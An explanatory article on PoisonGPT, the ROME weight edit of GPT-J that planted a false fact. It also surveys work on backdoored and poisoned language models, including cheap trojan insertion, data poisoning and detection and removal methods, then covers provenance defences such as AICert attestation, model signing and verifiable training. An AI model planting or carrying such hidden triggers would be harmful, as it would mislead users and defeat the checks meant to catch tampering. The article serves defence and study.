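An edit may also leave the old fact partly in place. In one set of experiments, researchers used ROME and similar methods to delete facts from models including GPT-J, then tried to recover them. Their attacks recovered the "deleted" information from an edited model 38% of the time, where an attack succeeded if the right answer appeared anywhere in a limited list of guesses. Some of the information remained in the vectors that pass between the model's layers, and some came back when the researchers reworded the question.

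The 38% figure does not apply to PoisonGPT, because those experiments tested deletion and Mithril replaced one answer with another. Armstrong's name may well remain somewhere in the model, though. A defender could use such traces to confirm that the answer about the moon landing had been changed, but would first need a reason to suspect it.

"Surgical" is a fair word for how little of the model ROME changes. It is too strong for the effect on the model's answers.

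### Later work on poisoned models

Anyone who asked PoisonGPT about the moon could easily find its false fact. Grimes used ROME to insert something harder to find, a trojan, also called a backdoor. A tester can question such a model at length and see normal answers, because the bad behaviour appears only when the input contains the trigger. ROME suited this purpose because it works on any layer that multiplies a vector by a matrix, and almost every model has many of these. The attacker also doesn't need examples of normal behaviour to preserve during the edit.

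Attackers can get similar results by corrupting a model's training text instead of editing its weights directly. AIhub's *What is AI poisoning* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers replaced 0.001% of the tokens in a popular training dataset with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to repeat harmful medical errors, yet they scored as well as clean models on standard medical benchmarks.

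This is much better evidence for Huynh and Hardouin's claim about benchmarks than their own ToxiGen comparison, because the medical benchmarks at least covered the subject the researchers had corrupted. But the experiment used poisoned training data, so it doesn't show how often a ROME edit would go undetected by the same benchmarks.

Poisoning a model has also become cheap. ThreatCluster's *AI Supply Chain Attacks and Model Poisoning Threats* lists a July 2026 demonstration in which the security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear put a backdoor into an open-weight model with ten training examples, for less than $100. The backdoor allowed remote code execution, so an attacker could run commands on somebody else's machine.

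Paxton-Fear's result matters for the comparison between false answers and malware. In 2023 a tampered model could mostly only mislead its reader. Many models now write software and operate computers, so altered weights can do the kind of damage that once required a malicious program. Huynh and Hardouin had anticipated this in a sentence about coding assistants that hide backdoors in the code they write.

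Defenders have had mixed results. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that simple methods of adding a backdoor often damage a model so badly that nobody would want to deploy it. For instance, the backdoored models were much easier to jailbreak, meaning to talk out of their safety training. People who test a model before using it could notice such damage, but the trigger was hard to recover even in these crude cases. The researchers sometimes knew which direction in the model's internal vectors corresponded to the attacker's goal, but this did not help them find it.

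A defender may be able to remove tampering without finding it. In latent adversarial training, the trainer disturbs a model's internal vectors in ways that bring out bad behaviour, and trains the model to behave well despite the disturbance. Experiments have found that this can greatly improve the removal of backdoors, even when the trainer doesn't know the trigger and can describe the unwanted response only vaguely. It would probably help less against a planted fact. A trainer can describe behaviour such as insulting the user or writing insecure code without knowing the details, but "gets one unknown fact wrong" is too vague to guide the training much.

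### How PoisonGPT entered security guidance

The supply-chain entry in OWASP's Top 10 for language model applications, a list many security teams use, describes PoisonGPT as "an actual attack" that worked by "bypassing Hugging Face safety features" and directly changing the model's parameters.

The part about the parameters is correct, but the part about safety features is not. Huynh and Hardouin never claimed to have defeated a check on the model's answers. They wrote only that one "could imagine" Hugging Face evaluating models before accepting them. Hugging Face controlled the real EleutherAI name and scanned for hidden code, but it did not check models for false facts.

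OWASP gives "lobotomisation" as another name for ROME. The word seems to come from the title of Huynh and Hardouin's post, where they used it jokingly to describe their model.

The entry's practical advice is better than its account of what happened. OWASP tells developers to attack a model themselves before adopting it, especially in the uses they have planned for it, and warns that someone can tune a model to pass published benchmarks. A school that followed this advice would have tested its history tutor with many history questions. It might still have missed the false answer about the moon landing, but it would have had a far better chance of finding it than by running ToxiGen.

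MITRE's account is more accurate. MITRE and Microsoft added PoisonGPT to ATLAS in November 2023, in an update about generative AI. The entry breaks the case into seven steps, from downloading GPT-J to the possible loss of public trust in its makers. MITRE wrote only that unwitting users "could have downloaded" the model, and none of the steps suggests that Mithril got past a safety check. MITRE classifies the edit as *Poison AI Model*, a technique defined broadly enough to cover direct changes to weights, corrupted training data and further fine-tuning.

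MITRE accepted the ToxiGen result too readily, concluding from the 0.1% gap that the altered model was "as effective" as the original and that its behaviour could be hard to detect. MITRE (2023) also said that people who downloaded the model were at risk of receiving and spreading misinformation, though there is no evidence that any of them were unaware of the edit.

Some of this caution was lost as the story spread. PromptRiskDB, a site that republishes ATLAS cases, still labels PoisonGPT an "exercise". But *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, from the security company AISLE, cites it as proof that model tampering has already happened "in the wild", a phrase that security people normally reserve for attacks on real victims. PoisonGPT isn't evidence of such an attack, though AISLE's broader warning about trusting a model after a few good answers is sound.

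### Real attacks on Hugging Face users

Open-OSS/privacy-filter, the fake OpenAI page that HiddenLayer identified on 7 May 2026, was a real attack. The page linked to OpenAI's documentation, but its instructions differed from the original's by telling users to run a program that came with the model.

That program first printed fake training output to look like an ordinary loader. It then called a function, named as if it checked the file's integrity, that turned off a security check on internet connections and fetched a command from a public text-sharing site. This let the attackers change the command at any time without editing the page on Hugging Face.

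On a Windows machine, the command ran in a hidden window and downloaded more software. One script set Microsoft's antivirus program to ignore a folder, then put the final program there. The final program collected saved passwords, browser cookies, Discord accounts and cryptocurrency wallets, took screenshots and sent everything to the attackers' server. The command failed on Linux and Mac computers.

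The attackers also put far more work into publicity than Mithril had. The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's list of trending models in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer found that 657 of the 667 accounts that liked it had names fitting one of two patterns that looked automatically generated, such as a first and last name followed by digits. Nobody knows how many real people ran the program. HiddenLayer found six more repositories with a nearly identical loader under another account, several named after popular models such as DeepSeek and Qwen.

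The privacy-filter case confirms Mithril's warning that a lookalike page can draw people in, or at least shows that criminals think it can. It is not evidence for Mithril's warning about hidden changes to a model's answers. Proof of how OpenAI trained its model would have helped only users who checked for it, and they could also have checked the publisher's name.

Earlier cases were also attacks through code. In 2024 the security firm JFrog found roughly 100 uploads on Hugging Face that performed hidden and unwanted actions when someone loaded them, according to Kowatek's *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices*. Most looked like harmless tests by researchers or curious users, but JFrog judged ten to be "truly malicious". Hugging Face had detected none of them.

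There seems to be no publicly documented case of a criminal or a government editing an open model's weights to plant a false fact and passing the model off as safe. One likely reason is that stolen passwords and cryptocurrency bring in money quickly, whereas a false answer makes money only if the right people download the model, ask the right question and act on the answer.

Propagandists also have an easier way to influence what models tell people. Risky Bulletin's *AI chatbot disinformation doubles in a year* reports that three organisations have warned that Russia is publishing millions of fake news articles a year, partly in the hope that AI models will absorb or cite them. Such disinformation can reach users of popular chatbots without anyone downloading a tampered model.

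The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried editing weights, because it is not obvious who would have noticed a quiet edit to a moderately popular model in 2024. Investigators found the malicious uploads because code can be scanned and stolen data has to be sent somewhere, but a model edited to give false answers needs no malicious code and sends no data. Lawfare similarly points out that when propaganda reaches people through chatbots, the conversations are private, so there is no public post for anyone to flag.

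## What a certificate of origin can prove

Mithril's answer to hidden edits was to let buyers check how a model was made. In *Open Source Is Crucial for AI Transparency but Needs More Tooling*, Huynh and Hardouin argued that publishing the training data and code is not enough for this. If Alice says she produced a model by running certain code on certain data, Bob can confirm it only by running the same code on the same data and getting exactly the same weights. If his weights differ, he can't tell whether Alice lied or the training just went differently the second time.

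Huynh and Hardouin expected Bob to fail because randomness in the software and hardware means that training rarely gives the same weights twice, and because a rerun is expensive. They put the cost of reproducing Llama 65B, an early Meta model, at $5 million. So a dishonest publisher could claim that a poisoned model was trained on a clean dataset, and nobody could disprove it.

### Repeating a training run exactly

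Developers can remove the software randomness by fixing the starting point of the random number generator. The hardware is harder to control, because computers round the result of nearly every operation, so the order of operations can change the final result. For example, if a machine that keeps three digits adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Different GPU models split long sums in different ways, and the tiny differences in their results grow over a training run.

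Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, overcame this problem on a small scale. Their trainer computes at higher precision than the final weights need, rounds at intervals, and logs which way it rounded in close cases so that an auditor can copy those choices. They got identical weights on three types of Nvidia GPU, for an image model with 23 million parameters and a language model with 117 million. If an auditor's weights differ from the trainer's, the two compare hashes of saved checkpoints to narrow the dispute to a single step, which a judge can rerun with little computation.

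By September 2026 this kind of check worked for a complete but small modern language model. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1.6-billion-parameter model from the company Gensyn. The team made all hardware add the numbers in each sum in the same order, and fed in the training data in an order that doesn't depend on the number of machines. Anyone can replay a training step on an ordinary GPU or an Apple computer and check that the result matches the published one bit for bit.

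Training this way was about five times slower than with normal optimised software, so Gensyn used far less training data than comparable models get, and Open-1B scores worse than they do. Replaying the whole run on one machine is infeasible, so Gensyn relies on many volunteers each checking some of the steps. Together they would have to check every step, since a few poisoned examples in one unchecked step could be enough to create a backdoor. The volunteers also depend on Gensyn's library of arithmetic operations, which the company calls proprietary.

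Exact repetition is becoming more common for other reasons too. According to *DASH* (2026), AI companies increasingly train in a deterministic mode because it helps them find faults, even though it can slow one major component by up to 37.9%. This mode guarantees the same result only on the same kind of machine, so it wouldn't help Bob if he had different GPUs. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls exact reproducibility "a tractable engineering problem", but bases this mostly on work on running models rather than training them.

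Mithril's first obstacle was real in 2023 but no longer justifies calling the check impossible. The second remains for large models, which few outsiders could afford to retrain even once. Replay also doesn't work when the training data is secret, or for older models such as GPT-J, whose makers did not train them this way.

### How a TPM records what a machine ran

AICert avoids the rerun by recording the training while it happens. It relies on the TPM, the security chip that BlindLlama also used. The chip has registers that each hold one hash. When the machine starts, the firmware hashes the next program and sends that hash, called the program's measurement, to the TPM before running the program. Each program then does the same for the one after it.

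The TPM never simply overwrites a register. It computes

new = H(old || measurement)

where H is the hash function and || means joining two values end to end. H is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse, so, as Arthur and Challener explain in *Platform Configuration Registers*, nobody can remove a measurement afterwards. On request, the chip signs the current values with a key that stays inside it. Engineers call the signed result a quote.

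A toy hash shows the effect with two components. The register starts at 0, and each new value is the remainder when 7 × old value + measurement is divided by 101. The genuine bootloader, the program that starts the operating system, has measurement 12, and the genuine operating system has measurement 30.

| What the machine loads | Register after the bootloader | Register after the operating system |
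|---|---|---|
| Both genuine | 12 | 13 |
| Altered bootloader (13), genuine system | 13 | 20 |
| Genuine bootloader, altered system (31) | 12 | 14 |

Changing either component changes the final value. An altered bootloader can't erase its own measurement, because the firmware recorded its hash before it ran. With the toy function, an attacker could still return the register to 13 by following the altered bootloader with a system whose measurement is 23. With a real hash function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find such a value.

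To make use of the signed value, someone has to know what the register should contain when the machine is running the right programs.

### One AICert run

Mithril Security's *AICert* (2023) includes a sample job that fine-tunes TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on a small set of example instructions. The run goes like this:

1. The model's builder creates a system image, a complete copy of the operating system and training software, and uploads it to Azure. This also produces a list of the register values to expect. AICert then rents a machine with a GPU and starts it from the image. Registers 0 to 3 record the firmware, and register 4 records the core of the operating system, including the rules that limit its network access.
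2. The server on the machine adds a hash of its own connection certificate to register 15. The builder's program asks for a quote, compares it with the expected values, and refuses to connect if they differ.
3. The builder sends a settings file that names the base model and the dataset, each fixed to an exact version. The server fetches them and adds hashes of the inputs to register 14.
4. Axolotl, an open-source fine-tuning program, trains the model. It has no outside connection at this point, so it can't pull in another model or more data.
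5. The server hashes the finished weights and adds that hash to register 8.
6. Azure's virtual TPM signs the registers, and the builder receives the model together with the certificate.
7. A buyer runs AICert's verification command, which checks the signature and the software. The buyer then has to compare the hashes of the inputs and the weights by hand.

Mithril Security's *Attestation with Trusted Platform Modules* explains that the last comparison is manual because AICert cannot determine which model or data the buyer wanted. A buyer who skips this comparison learns only that genuine AICert software trained a model.

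Mithril Security's *AICert tech overview* lists two things the buyer has to trust: the cloud provider, as with BlindLlama, and AICert's own code. But the buyer no longer has to take the builder's word about which data and code went into the model. Mithril advertised no slowdown, which is plausible because the extra work happens before and after training.

### Version 1.0 and the Secure AI Bill of Materials

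Mithril opened AICert's public code repository on 4 July 2023, within days of uploading PoisonGPT, and announced version 1.0 about a year later with support from the Future of Life Institute. The two organisations called the certificate a Secure AI Bill of Materials. A bill of materials lists everything that went into a product, and software companies already make such lists for their programs. Anyone can write a false list, so Aguirre and Millet proposed having the TPM sign the list together with the hash of the weights. They also included the amount of computing used, which they hoped would help regulators enforce rules on AI training.

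Version 1.0 of AICert covered only fine-tuning, so it could not certify how the base model had been made. Millet said in *AICert v1.0* that Mithril wanted to extend the tool to full training. The released version also ran only on Azure and accepted only data that was already public online, and no outside firm had audited it.

These limits undercut much of the marketing. On its *AICert* product page, Mithril Security offered to "prove absence of copyrighted data for training". A version 1.0 certificate could at best do this for the fine-tuning data, while the base model might have been trained on copyrighted books. Aguirre and Millet also wrote that a verifier could confirm that fine-tuning had introduced no backdoors, but later in the article they conceded that the project had not yet addressed poisoned models and datasets.

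Mithril was more careful in its documentation. In *Welcome to AICert!* it told users not to run the tool in production and said somebody still had to inspect the code and data. RAND's guide, as of August 2025, repeated the warning about production use. Development had probably stopped by then, since a software catalogue that checked the repository in May 2025 found no new code after 25 June 2024.

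### Four cases

Suppose the school in Mithril's story buys a history tutor that a company fine-tuned from GPT-J using AICert.

If someone edits the tutor's weights after certification, the school can detect the change because the hash of the file it received won't match the one in the certificate.

If the company unknowingly started from the EleuterAI copy, however, the certificate is valid and accurately lists the altered model as the base. The school is protected only if somebody notices the missing "h" or compares the base model's hash with the real GPT-J's. If the attacker had used a new brand instead, probably neither check would have helped.

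A model trained on poisoned data also gets a valid certificate. The hash proves which dataset the company used, but the school or someone it trusts still has to read that dataset and find the bad examples, and there may be very few of them. In a 2026 proposal for an internet standard, Sharif cites research in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise a model, whatever its size. The certificate would still help afterwards, because investigators would know exactly which data to search.

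If the school never checks the certificate, it gets no protection, because the tutor loads and answers questions the same way with or without one.

As released, AICert would not have stopped PoisonGPT. EleutherAI had trained GPT-J from scratch, which version 1.0 couldn't certify, so there would have been no certificate to check the copy against. If AICert had covered full training and EleutherAI had used it, anyone who compared the hashes could have seen that the copy's weights were not the originals, but the comparison would not have revealed the false fact.

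Mithril's more ambitious idea was a market in which buyers refuse models without certificates. An attacker using a new brand name would then have to put the edit on record. The design on the product page let builders supply any training code, so a certificate for a model edited with ROME would include the hash of the program that performs the edit. A reviewer could find the line about Yuri Gagarin by reading that program, though not by reading the weights. This is the best argument for certificates of origin, but it depends on having reviewers and on builders being willing to show them the code.

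### What a signature would have done

EleutherAI could have offered a much simpler defence against the fake GPT-J by signing its files. A publisher signs with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The copy on the EleuterAI page would have had either no signature or somebody else's, so anyone who checked could have identified the fake without a record of the training.

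In 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, produced a standard for signing models. The signing tool hashes each of a model's files, puts the hashes in one list and signs the list (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*). The user gives the verification tool the model, the signature and the identity of the expected signer.

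Verification depends on the user entering the correct publisher identity. The owner of the EleuterAI account could have validly signed the poisoned model as EleuterAI, and a user who typed that misspelled name in the verification command would have seen it succeed. Users need to get the publisher's identity from somewhere other than the page they are checking.

A signature also doesn't show how the publisher made the model. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from another industry coalition, proposes steps towards signed records with more information, and OpenSSF plans to add fields for training data and hardware. But a publisher could still sign a false statement about its training data, and to rule that out the buyer needs evidence from the training itself.

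### Stronger proofs and their costs

*LAMINATOR* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) trains the model inside a secure enclave, which then signs a statement linking the hashes of the data, the settings and the finished weights. The enclave can also certify facts about data that the buyer never sees, such as the share of women in it. These signed statements are called property cards, after the model cards in which publishers describe their models. The buyer has to trust the chip maker instead of the cloud company's software, and stolen signing keys are a danger here too.

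Another option is to certify a test result instead of the training. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) put a model and an auditor's test into an enclave together, so that neither side sees the other's secrets. The enclave publishes a signed score with the model's hash, and users can later confirm that they are using the model that was tested. Such an audit of PoisonGPT with ToxiGen would have correctly certified a normal-looking score despite the tampering.

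Zero-knowledge proofs can show that someone carried out a computation correctly, without revealing the private inputs or requiring trust in hardware. Proving a language model's full training run this way is still far too slow to be practical. Despite its title, *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo et al., 2026) describes a way to prove a test result instead. The trainer commits to a fixed set of weights before the auditor picks the test questions, so the trainer can't tune the model to them. The trainer then proves what score those weights get. Such a test would catch PoisonGPT's false claim about the moon landing only if the auditor thought to ask about it.

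| Evidence | What it proves | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Public replay (Donaghy and colleagues) | The published data and code produced these weights | Training about 5 times slower |
| Enclave property card (Duddu and colleagues) | Data and settings with these hashes produced these weights | At most 0.32% on top of training in an enclave |
| Attestable audit (Schnabl and colleagues) | This model got this score on this test | $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, against $0.12 on an ordinary GPU |
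| Zero-knowledge proof of training | The stated recipe produced these weights | About 15 minutes per training step for a small image model |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a test result (Liang and colleagues) | Fixed weights got this score on questions chosen later | 41–59 seconds at 1.1–1.5 billion parameters, 131 seconds at 13 billion |

The overheads are not directly comparable. The property cards seem to add almost none because Duddu and colleagues counted only the hashing and signing, and assumed that training already ran inside an enclave. They also worked without GPUs. Their longest run took 59 hours for a text classifier with about two million parameters, and GPT-J has three thousand times as many. Most of the attestable audit's overhead also comes from running a language model on an ordinary processor. Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead of perhaps five times with GPUs that support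 enclaves. Liang and colleagues' times cover the main operations inside the model, not a complete proof.

Cisco released a different kind of tool in 2026, the *Model Provenance Kit*, which it compares to a DNA test. The kit infers a model's ancestry from the model itself, so it doesn't need the publisher's cooperation. For PoisonGPT, a correct result would be that the model descends from GPT-J, which would have reassured the school even though the model had been tampered with.

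Signing is the only one of these methods with clear evidence of adoption by large model sites. Nvidia has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. HiddenLayer, which helped write the standard, reports that Google's Kaggle is adopting it too. The software is still young, and its developers labelled the October 2025 release, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), as alpha.

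To verify even an Nvidia model, a user has to install a separate tool, download the signature and Nvidia's public certificate, and run a command. Few people will do that for every download. Programs that load models could run the check automatically and refuse any model that fails, but they would first need a reliable list of which key belongs to which publisher.
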